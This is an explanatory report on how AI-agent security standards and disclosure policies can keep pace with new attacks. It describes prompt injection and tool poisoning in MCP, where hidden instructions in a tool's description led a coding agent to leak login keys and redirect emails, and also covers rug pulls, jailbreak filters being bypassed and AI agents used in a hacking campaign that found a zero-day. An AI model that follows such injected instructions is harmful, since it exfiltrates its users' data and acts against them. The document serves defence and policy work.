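# How fast a safety standard can change when a new AI vulnerability appears

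## AI agents, their standards and the attacks that force a change

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, files or other programs, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use standards to build, buy and certify agents. Standards are written requirements that many makers or users follow by choice, contract or law. Most standards change over months or years, but attackers can use a new way of hijacking agents against real victims much sooner. The people who maintain a standard must then decide whether to change it at once, while they know little about the attack, or take the time their procedures normally allow.

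### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines agents as systems that take in information from an environment and autonomously carry out actions toward a specified goal. It comes from three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. Such a system typically has at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. An agent logs in on behalf of a user, chains one tool call to the next and finishes the job without stopping for approval, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. The market researcher IDC, cited by Microsoft (2026), estimates that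 companies had 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and projects more than 2.2 billion by 2030.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained or configured it not to do, and the attacker is usually the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them, so the user is usually the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. An applicant may get an interview by hiding a line of text in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

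Prompt injection does more damage once the model has tools. Microsoft points out that an injection can trigger an action by an agent, whereas it can slant the summary in a program that only summarises text.

### Tool poisoning

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek (2026) calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. A tool's provider runs a server, and the agent's application runs a client that gets a list of available tools from the server. Each entry gives the tool's name, the inputs it expects and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to work out when and how to use the tool.

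*MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, explains how an attacker can exploit that description. The model receives the whole text, while the user typically sees a simplified version, so whoever controls the description can give the model instructions that the user never sees. This attack, which Invariant Labs called tool poisoning, is a form of prompt injection in which the hidden instructions come with the tool.

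Invariant Labs tried the attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent. A tool that supposedly only added two numbers got the agent to read the user's configuration file and private login keys and pass them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog left out the part of the input that contained the key. In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to both a trusted email server and a malicious server. Without having to run, the malicious tool changed how the agent used the trusted one through text in its description, and the agent sent all emails to the attacker even when the user had named someone else. Invariant Labs also described a "rug pull", in which a server's owner waits until the user has approved a harmless tool and then rewrites its description.

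These were demonstrations, but by June 2026 Microsoft was reporting the same techniques against a growing range of agents inside companies. In its example, a finance team's agent checks supplier invoices with the help of an outside service, which the team approved without a separate security review. A developer at the provider later changes the tool's description, and the new text goes live without fresh approval. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends out a summary of thirty unpaid invoices along with the query. Because the agent had permission for every step, this may not trigger an alarm. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against agents.

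### Why a patch does not end it

Tool poisoning is an exploit class, a family of attacks that share one underlying weakness. Fixing a single instance does not end them, whereas an ordinary software bug sits in one product and is gone once users install the maker's patch. Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among the companies and products vulnerable to tool poisoning, and expected the attack to work on any client that did not properly check or display tool descriptions.

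Nobody owns the whole affected system. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) divide it into six layers with different owners: the model, the host application, the client software, the tool server, the network, and the registries through which people find servers. They assign tool poisoning to the registries because that is the earliest point at which anyone could stop it. But a registry can inspect only what a server's owner submits, and a rug pull happens after submission. The researchers also credit 11 of 13 existing defences with covering tool poisoning, by which they mean that the defences are in the right position to catch the attack. They did not measure how often each defence catches it.

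Prompt injection is hard to fix because of how language models work. David C compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries cure SQL injection by stopping the database from treating the input as a command. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and advises designers to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds. Responding to the tool-poisoning disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison similarly argued that anyone who combines tools that act for a user with text from strangers is in effect letting the strangers use the tools. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, that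 supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

Partial fixes do exist, and several parties could have acted on tool poisoning. Invariant Labs, Microsoft, David C and Rostamzadeh and colleagues between them point to these:

| Who could act | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of clients and host applications | Show users the full description; keep a digital fingerprint of it and refuse a changed version | A description that was malicious from the start and that the user approved unread |
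| Registries | Inspect descriptions before listing a server | Changes after listing |
| Model developers | Train models to put their user's instructions above anything in outside text | Attacks that get past the training |
| Companies that deploy agents | Switch off tools the agent does not need; require human approval for high-impact actions | Harmful steps that look routine |
| The protocol's maintainers | Write such measures into the specification | Clients that ignore the specification |

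The fingerprint comes closest to a proper patch. It would stop the rug pull in any client that used it, but not the other attacks in the same class.

### Four kinds of standard

How much the maintainers of a standard can achieve depends on why people follow it.

A technical protocol such as MCP sets out how programs exchange messages. Engineers from the companies that use the protocol write most of it. Anthropic has donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The project changes the text through its own proposals and releases. Developers follow the message format because software that departs from it will not connect. Nothing similar enforces the security rules, since a client that ignores them can still connect. The maintainers acknowledge in the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification that they cannot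 enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

In a certification scheme, an outside auditor checks that a company meets a list of requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO 42001, on the management of AI, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes SOC 2, on the security of customer data. The security vendor Cycode, in *OWASP MCP Top 10*, counts both among the schemes that concern agents' behaviour or credentials. The law does not generally require a company to hold either, but customers often do by contract.

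Voluntary guidance binds nobody, and there is already a lot of it:

- NIST opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The *Key Practices* of NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary too.
- Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, offer a common vocabulary of attacks and mitigations for other standards to draw on. It is a draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026.
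- An industry group drafted its own advice in January 2026, Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*.
- OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of security risks, has tool poisoning third on its list of ten for MCP. The list is still a beta.

The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's guidance on agents may become part of procurement requirements, supplier checks and perhaps regulators' expectations.

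Finally, some standards have legal effect because a law refers to them. Under the EU AI Act, European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements. US regulators can go further and incorporate a standard into a regulation by reference. Everyone the regulation covers must then follow the edition it names, even after the standards body has issued a better one, so a quick amendment may not change anyone's legal duties.

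### From discovery to adoption

In the usual order, someone discovers an attack and reports it privately to the makers of the affected products, who get a disclosure window of some days before the attack is published. The makers develop a mitigation, a measure that reduces the harm but may not remove the vulnerability. The standards body then changes its text, and makers and users adopt what the new text requires. Real cases skip steps or take them out of order, and a maker can ship a mitigation while the committee is still debating the change.

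A standards body controls only one step in this process, revising the text of the standard. It can invite reports of vulnerabilities and press for adoption by setting deadlines or, in a certification scheme, by having auditors withhold certificates. But it cannot control when vulnerabilities are discovered, and it does not write the code in other people's products.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already had some rules relevant to tool poisoning before the attack was disclosed. The version dated 26 March 2025, six days before the disclosure, required clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels that accompany a tool's description and mark the tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. The rule did not name the description itself, which could be seen as a gap, and the 2026 text keeps the same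 sentence. The specification's overview is broader. It covers descriptions of tool behaviour in general, with annotations as the example, and requires the user's explicit consent before an agent invokes any tool. In Invariant Labs' test, the keys were leaked even though Cursor's dialog arguably met the letter of the consent rule.

Adoption has been the bigger problem. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an eleven-step attack. At the fifth step, the client stores the tool descriptions without validating them, and every later step depends on that. In March 2026, nearly a year after introducing their own labels, the protocol's maintainers acknowledged on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that many servers shipped without any. They also reported that clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults,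 and that most treated installing a server as sufficient proof that it deserved trust. Better wording about descriptions would have depended on the same clients to apply it.

### The costs of delay and of haste

Delay can leave systems exposed for years, as David C shows with SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, its use peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears a similar wave from prompt injection as companies build AI into most of their applications. Agents also leave people less time to step in. Pogorelec writes that one bad instruction can reach live data in the time it takes to log the request.

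The most likely problem with changing a standard in haste is that attackers will evade the new rule. After a disclosure, the obvious quick requirement is a filter that blocks the known attack phrases. David C warns against relying on this, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A certification scheme that adopted such a rule would certify products that were still open to the same class of attack.

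A rushed rule can also help attackers. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a malicious server can put a read-only label on a tool that deletes files. If MCP's maintainers had told clients to skip the confirmation dialog for any tool with that label, such a server could have bypassed the dialog. The maintainers spotted this problem in review, when one of the protocol's creators asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. They decided to call every label a hint. In March 2026, they had five more proposals open for labels or related features. A maintainer had objected to an early draft of one because he could not see what a client would do differently. Such questions slow a standard down, but they also help reviewers find bad rules.

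Taking a rule back is also difficult. When MCP moved to a new version in July 2026, companies had twelve months to stop using the old ones, SecurityWeek reported. Removing a mistaken requirement could take about as long if makers had already built it into their products.

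## Judging how much time there is

When someone reports an attack, the maintainers of a standard need to estimate how long attackers will take to use it widely and how long a defence will take to reach users. Users are unprotected during the gap between the two. If attackers need three days after publication and the defence takes ten, the gap is a week. If the defence has to wait nine months for a new edition of the standard, the gap is nearly nine months.

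Nobody knows in advance how long attackers will take to exploit a new AI vulnerability or how long developers will take to respond. There is plenty of data on how quickly attackers exploit ordinary software, and there are a handful of experiments on how quickly AI developers can respond.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that attackers in 2025 began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch came out. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average can fall before the patch date only if it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. So a standards body may not hear of an attack until it already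 has victims. But this average is a poor forecast for a flaw that a researcher has just reported privately.

For that case it is better to count from publication. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026, as Pogorelec reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). On average, exploitation began three days after disclosure. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 without a login or any action by the user.

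VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* gives a much longer time, a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to its listing as known to be exploited, down from 120 days in 2025. Rapid7's figure is probably lower because it covers only serious flaws from one quarter. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 23% of the listed flaws by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025, so attackers are getting faster on some measures but not on others.

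All these figures leave out the flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). By late September, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had gained more than 67,000 entries for the year. By those counts, Google saw attackers use fewer than one in 400. The timing data therefore show how soon exploitation is likely to start if it starts at all, and a body that treated every report as an emergency would nearly always be wrong.

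The number of zero-days has been fairly stable. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise in 2026 to faster use of high-risk flaws, and think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and work out what a patch fixed. They saw one group of attackers exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), who works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, suggests assuming that attackers need no time to get from a patch to an exploit, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model.

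Rapid7's Christiaan Beek is more sceptical. He told Pogorelec that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation, and that only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked described AI as a working part of an attack. Both views could be right, because Beek is describing typical attackers, while defenders have to plan for the fastest ones.

The delay between publication and attack can be shorter for a jailbreak than for a software vulnerability, because the published prompt usually is the exploit and anyone can paste it in. Attackers seem to have been slower to use tool poisoning. Invariant Labs published the technique in April 2025, and by June 2026 Microsoft was reporting its use against companies' agents. Those fourteen months are an upper limit on the delay, because attackers may well have used the technique for some time before anyone noticed.

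### The eleven-minute case

Attackers can also find a flaw themselves during an attack. In September 2026, someone directed AI agents to attack several East Asian universities and get shell access, which is the ability to run commands on a machine. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) covers the account of the campaign that Amazon published on 20 November. Amazon's investigators could follow the agents' work because the operator had left the control panel open to the internet without a password. They link the operator to China with moderate confidence.

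One of the servers ran MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical scans. The agents mapped the program, found its upload feature and tested whether they could write files outside the upload folder. They could, through a flaw its maintainers did not know about. They wrote the first file about 11 minutes after they started mapping the program.

Eleven minutes is a poor general estimate. The agents spent about 16 hours on another university's database and made no progress, and on a third machine they tried more than 30,000 password combinations without success. MONAI Label was an easy target because it runs without a login by default and had a familiar kind of flaw. Full control of the server also took longer. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the agents got it in a separate session, by planting a file that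 the server would run when starting a new process.

The defence was far slower than the attack. Amazon found the control panel on 10 September. MONAI Label's maintainers added a fix to the source code on 19 October, but on 21 November users still had no new version to install. Two days later, CISA gave US federal agencies until 26 November to deal with the flaw, but setting a deadline did not make a fixed version available. The Hacker News advised users to block outside access to the server and turn on the login.

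Attackers are also finding further victims faster. In another case, a Chinese attacker had a DeepSeek model choose the targets. The model did hundreds of hours of manual work in minutes, according to researchers quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*.

### How quickly a defence against jailbreaks can follow

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a jailbreak strategy after seeing only a few successful prompts, using six strategies. A language model wrote many variations on those prompts, which the researchers used to build several defences. The best was a filter, a separate model trained to recognise such prompts before they reached the main model. After one example of each strategy, the filter cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants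 of the strategies it had not seen.

This is good evidence that a developer can stop people from copying a known jailbreak before understanding the underlying weakness. But the developer has to spot the first example, which may be hard if the attacker keeps it private. The attackers in the experiment also did not adapt their attacks to the new filter.

Later filters have been tested by people who did try to get around them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with weapons, such as chemical weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through all eight levels within days. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a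 successor that needs less compute. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours.

Most published defences have done much worse against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and these attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly used fixed sets of known attacks, so they showed little about how the defences would perform against new ones.

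These results are compatible because a quick filter stops most people who copy a published jailbreak, but a skilled attacker with time to experiment will probably get past it. None of these studies measured how many days a filter lasts once attackers start working on it, which is what a maintainer would most like to know.

Prompt injection is harder to filter than requests for instructions on making weapons. Few legitimate users need instructions for making a nerve agent, so a filter can be strict. An injected instruction may be to forward an email or look up an invoice, which the agent's user also asks for. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It had just updated its browser agent against a new class of injections found by its own automated attacker. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already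 reached a similar view, and NIST's proof also supports it.

Maintainers should therefore estimate the time to a partial defence and expect to need another one later. That time depends heavily on who runs the model. A developer that hosts its own model can turn on a new filter for every user at once, so there is no patch gap. It cannot do that for a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

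### Stopgaps that need no patch

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that software companies usually understand an urgent flaw and write the patch quickly. Testing and delivery take longer, because a bad update can destroy users' data or leave a phone unable to start, and because many users put off installing updates. Some makers are speeding up delivery. Chrome is moving to weekly security updates and trying out two a week, according to a post on the Android Enterprise Community site.

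A company can avoid much of the delay by switching off the vulnerable feature. Silvanovich describes feature flags, which are settings that a program reads from its maker's server to turn parts of itself on or off. Apple used one in 2019 to disable Group FaceTime after people found that callers could eavesdrop. The maker can test the program in advance with the flag on and off, so nobody has to ship untested code in an emergency, and the message that changes the flag is tiny. Meta's video-calling software contains two versions of the same library, so Meta can switch users back to the old version if the new one causes trouble.

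The same approach would work for agents. A client's maker could build in a switch that cuts off outside tool servers, or one that makes the agent ask before it sends anything out of the company. The company deploying the agent can often act without the maker, by removing a server or replacing the agent's login with a read-only one. In Microsoft's example of the finance agent, the company could have disconnected the outside invoice service. Staff would then have had to check suppliers by hand for a while, a real inconvenience but a minor one compared with leaking thirty unpaid invoices.

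Most of these switches help only if someone built them before the attack. A standards body could require them in an ordinary revision, with full debate. In an emergency, it would then need only to issue a short notice telling people to use them. That seems a better use of a slow process than trying to predict the next attack.

A stopgap also gives the maker time to fix the flaw properly. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to publicly known flaws, and that more thorough patches might have prevented them. More recently, Microsoft had to fix a Windows flaw caused by its incomplete patch for an earlier one.

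### Five questions for triage

Five questions cover most of what a maintainer needs to know in the first day or two:

1. Are attackers using it against real victims? A yes means that the time before exploitation has already run out. A no is weaker evidence, since Amazon learned of the MONAI Label attack only because the operator was careless.
2. Does a mitigation exist that people can use today? A fix in the source code does not count until users can install it, but a stopgap does.
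3. How many products share the weakness? If only one does, its maker can usually deal with it alone. If many do, the standard may be the only text that all their makers read.
4. Can victims undo the harm? A company can replace a stolen login key, although it can't undo what the thief did with it in the meantime. Nobody can recall a leaked document.
5. Can others find it independently? If they can, keeping the attack secret buys less time.

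There is some data on the last question. Google compared two automated tools that look for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, one based on a language model and one that generates test programs and watches for failures. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* reports that 25% of the flaws the tools found over six months overlapped, and that the likely overlap is about 60%, based on separate experiments. The two tools work in very different ways, so the findings of two attackers using similar AI models might overlap more. Fifteen people reported the recent Windows flaw. Silvanovich adds that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, only how much damage it does, so a maintainer should not assume that a minor flaw will stay hidden.

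The answers for tool poisoning and for a typical jailbreak of one hosted model look quite different:

| Question | Tool poisoning | Jailbreak of a single hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers using it? | Not as far as anyone had reported in April 2025; yes by June 2026 | Assume so once the prompt is public |
| Is there a mitigation? | Partial: disconnect untrusted servers, show full descriptions, refuse changed ones | Usually: the developer can train and turn on a filter |
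| How many products share it? | Many clients from different makers | One, unless the prompt also works elsewhere |
| Can victims undo the harm? | Partly: they can replace keys but not recall data | It depends on what the model gave away |
| Can others find it? | Yes, and they can easily reword it | Probably |

In April 2025, tool poisoning warranted a warning within days, even though nobody had reported any victims. Many products shared the weakness, some of the possible harm was permanent, and Invariant Labs had published enough for others to repeat the attack. The warning could have included instructions for companies to disconnect servers they did not trust and a request for client makers to detect changed descriptions. The maintainers would then have had some weeks to improve the wording of the specification. By June 2026, attacks were under way, so there was much less reason to wait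 for perfect wording.

The jailbreak may be just as urgent, but the developer is the one who has to act quickly. It can block copies of the prompt before a committee could meet, and a rule about one prompt would soon be useless. The maintainers should still try the prompt on several other models on the day they hear of it. If it works on those too, or on models that people have already downloaded, no single developer can fix the problem, and it starts to look more like tool poisoning.

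## Setting how long an attack stays secret

If nobody is exploiting a flaw yet, the person who found it and the people who can fix it may keep the details to themselves while they work. The usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and publishes after an agreed or announced period. The most common period has long been 90 days. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, which both report many flaws in other companies' software, announced that they would cut the period to as little as 30 days.

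### From private report to publication

The finder first sends a technical description of the flaw and a planned publication date to whoever has to write the fix. Project Zero (2019) says in its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, that it normally refuses to send the report to anyone else, even organisations that the flaw affects. In its experience, wider sharing under an embargo makes leaks more likely and patches slower. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero tells outsiders the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of the report, but gives no technical details. Companies that build on the product then know that a fix may be coming and can prepare to ship it.

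The maker should acknowledge the report and decide whether to treat the flaw as a security problem. If the maker refuses to fix it, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that an ordinary bug needs no secrecy. If the maker does not answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which puts finders in touch with makers.

The maker then writes and tests a fix. Project Zero's researchers often suggest the patch. In several cases, a maker's first attempt was incomplete or added a new flaw. Finally, the finder publishes the details, usually with code that demonstrates the flaw, so that others can test the fix and look for similar problems.

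Projects that work in public have trouble following this sequence. Project Zero regards a public change to source code as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers study such changes even when nobody labels them as security fixes. The same should be true of a standard, since attackers would learn exactly what to try from a public proposal that agents' software must reject changed tool descriptions. A standards body that wants to use the disclosure window therefore has to draft its amendment privately in a small group and show it to everyone else on the day of publication.

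### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

Publishing a flaw immediately reveals it to every attacker before anyone has a fix. Letting the maker decide when to publish has also worked poorly. Project Zero's researchers did this for over a decade before they set deadlines, and many fixes took more than six months. Some never came.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice between these extremes. A planner who considers everyone's costs decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker typically releases it later than would be best for society, probably because it pays the whole cost of hurrying but bears only part of what users lose to attackers. A deadline gives the maker more reason to hurry, because users lose more once every attacker knows about the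 flaw.

Suppose, for illustration, that each day of delaying a patch saves the maker $10,000 in engineering costs. While the flaw is secret, each day of delay also costs users $20,000 in expected losses, and the maker bears a fifth of that, or $4,000. The maker therefore waits, although society as a whole loses money. After the flaw is published, users' expected losses rise to $100,000 a day. The maker's share is now $20,000, more than it saves by waiting, so it wants to ship the patch as soon as it can.

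If the quickest possible patch takes 30 days, users' losses before the patch depend on the deadline as follows:

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Users' losses before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None: publish at once | Day 30 | $3 million |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $600,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $1.8 million |

The best deadline here is the shortest one the maker can meet. In the full model, too, the patch sometimes arrives on the day of disclosure.

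Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, and that the planner can shorten the period if some users have a workaround. Users of agents often have one, since they can disconnect an outside tool server while they wait for the patch. But workarounds can raise the total cost, because users who have them impose costs on those who do not. For example, early publication might hurt a firm that can't run its business without the vulnerable agent, even if it suits everyone else.

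Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Oracle's Gambit* that a secret period helps only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, makers can patch it before someone else finds it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out from it how to attack. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions, and that AI developers could restore the defenders' head start by giving them new models before the public. Mozilla, for instance, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. In the paper's game-theoretic model, early access for defenders beats releasing to everyone at once. But its estimates of AI capabilities came from a panel of language models, so it is more useful for understanding why early access might help than for estimating how much.

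### Whether deadlines speed up patching

By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and makers had released a patch in time for 95.5% of them. That figure includes patches released during a 14-day extension, which the team introduced in February 2015 for makers with a fix nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Those 238 were 80% of the flaws that had missed the 90-day deadline, which suggests that makers were working towards that date.

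Project Zero also reports that one maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled how often it released security updates. Project Zero set the deadlines itself, and its before-and-after comparisons don't include a group of makers without deadlines. Some of the makers it studied might have become faster even without the deadlines.

At least one version of the policy had little effect. In 2020 Project Zero tried waiting the full 90 days to publish even if the maker had fixed the flaw earlier, hoping that makers would ship early to give their users more time to install the patch. *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, quotes a 2021 post in which Willis wrote that the team saw no significant shift in how long patches took. Deadlines seem to get makers to finish on time, but rewarding them for finishing early may not speed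 them up much.

The finder also has to enforce the deadline. As of July 2025, Project Zero had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, and it brought the total time allowed to 216 days.

Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely changes what attackers can do. A typical report covers one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. The argument is much weaker for AI, because a jailbreak prompt or a poisoned tool description needs almost no extra work to use. Project Zero itself notes that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that need little extra work, such as design flaws.

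### The changes of November 2026

Under its old rule, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to release a patch, then withheld the details for another 30 days while users installed it. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced a simpler policy called "Full X", under which the team publishes the details X days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. X is 90 at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The new policy removes both the extra time for installing patches and the 14-day extension.

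At first, this will give some makers more time before publication. In the old policy's examples, Project Zero would publish on day 77 if the maker released a fix on day 47, and on day 113 if the fix came on day 83. Under Full 90, it would publish both flaws on day 90. Under Full 60, it would publish both on day 60, so the faster maker's users would have 13 days to install the patch, and the slower maker's flaw would be public 23 days before its patch.

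Anthropic announced its own change three days later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines. The two policies compare as follows:

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old window | 90 days | 90 days |
| New window | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
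| Extra time after a patch | None (was 30 days) | 30 days before full technical details (was 45) |
| Flaw under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maker does not respond | Publishes at the deadline | Aims to go to a coordinator after 15 days (was 30) |
| Hard cases | Rare exceptions, as for Spectre and Meltdown | Agrees a timeline with the maker |

Both organisations' main reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw during the secret period. Anthropic adds that models can now help write fixes, so makers should need less time. Silvanovich also has a practical reason. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with each maker over whether a flaw is fixed. A fixed date needs no negotiation, and software can apply it.

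Anthropic waits after a patch before disclosing the details of an attack, but Silvanovich disagrees with waiting. She assumes attackers can exploit a patch quickly, so she thinks a further 30 days of silence only creates a false sense of secrecy. Her argument seems stronger than Anthropic's for ordinary software, but it applies less well to hosted AI models. When a developer adds a filter on its own servers, attackers have no patch to analyze, and a short delay might protect other developers who are still working on their own filters.

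The makers that Project Zero consulted objected to a sudden cut in the deadline. They feared that attackers would learn about unfixed flaws while makers were still improving their processes, and that makers would prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones that had no deadline. Some makers might also stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Project Zero therefore spread the cut over more than a year. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice, but it promises to include a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch.

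Standards bodies should take the last objection seriously, because a committee that meets four times a year cannot amend its text in 30 days, and its members may ignore a deadline that always passes between meetings. Anthropic has let its own deadlines slip. It still had unpublished serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the software's makers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic also exempts flaws that its AI found and no person has reviewed, but does not say what deadline they get.

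### Whether serious flaws should get less time

Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws than minor ones. Project Zero does not, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw. Both policies can be consistent with the same facts. Even if two flaws are equally easy to find, each extra day without a fix does more harm when the flaw is more damaging. In the model of Arora and colleagues, that is a reason to give the maker of the more damaging flaw less time.

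The reasons for ignoring severity are mostly practical. Project Zero reports only flaws that substantially affect security, so it loses little by treating them alike, and it avoids arguing with vendors about ratings. A single window also seems better for agents. The same injected instruction is harmless in an agent that only reads public web pages and disastrous in one that can pay invoices, and the maintainers of a standard cannot see what each company's agents can do.

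### Flaws in the standard itself

Some flaws can only be fixed by changing a specification or an RFC (one of the documents that define internet protocols), and Anthropic accepts that this may take longer than 30 or 45 days. In these cases it will agree a timeline with the maker, and it sets no upper limit on its length.

The extra time is reasonable, but it does not stop others from finding the flaw just as quickly. A specification may also have dozens of implementers and no single maker to negotiate with. It would be better to keep the normal deadline for a stopgap, such as a notice to companies to turn a feature off, and allow more time only for the permanent wording. Whoever found the flaw could publish it once the stopgap was in place.

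### The arithmetic of rediscovery

A simple model shows how much secrecy a given window buys. Suppose that other people find the flaw at random, with the same chance every day, and that it takes them *m* days on average. The chance that someone else has found it within *T* days is then

1 − exp(−*T*/*m*).

Nobody has measured *m* for AI vulnerabilities, so the two values below are only illustrations. One stands for slow rediscovery and the other for rediscovery three times as fast.

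| Disclosure window | Chance of rediscovery if *m* = 180 days | Chance if *m* = 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4% | 11% |
| 30 days | 15% | 39% |
| 45 days | 22% | 53% |
| 60 days | 28% | 63% |
| 90 days | 39% | 78% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of *T* to *m*. If AI has made rediscovery three times as fast, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 only returns the risk to its earlier level of 39%. Lowering it to 15% would require a ten-day window.

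These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because many of the people who rediscover a flaw are researchers who will report it. If one in ten of the people who rediscover it is an attacker, and *m* is 60 days, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is about 5% in 30 days and 14% in 90. The formula also assumes a steady rate of rediscovery, but the release of a stronger AI model could lead many people to the same flaw in the same week. A finder who knows such a release is coming has good reason to set the deadline before it.

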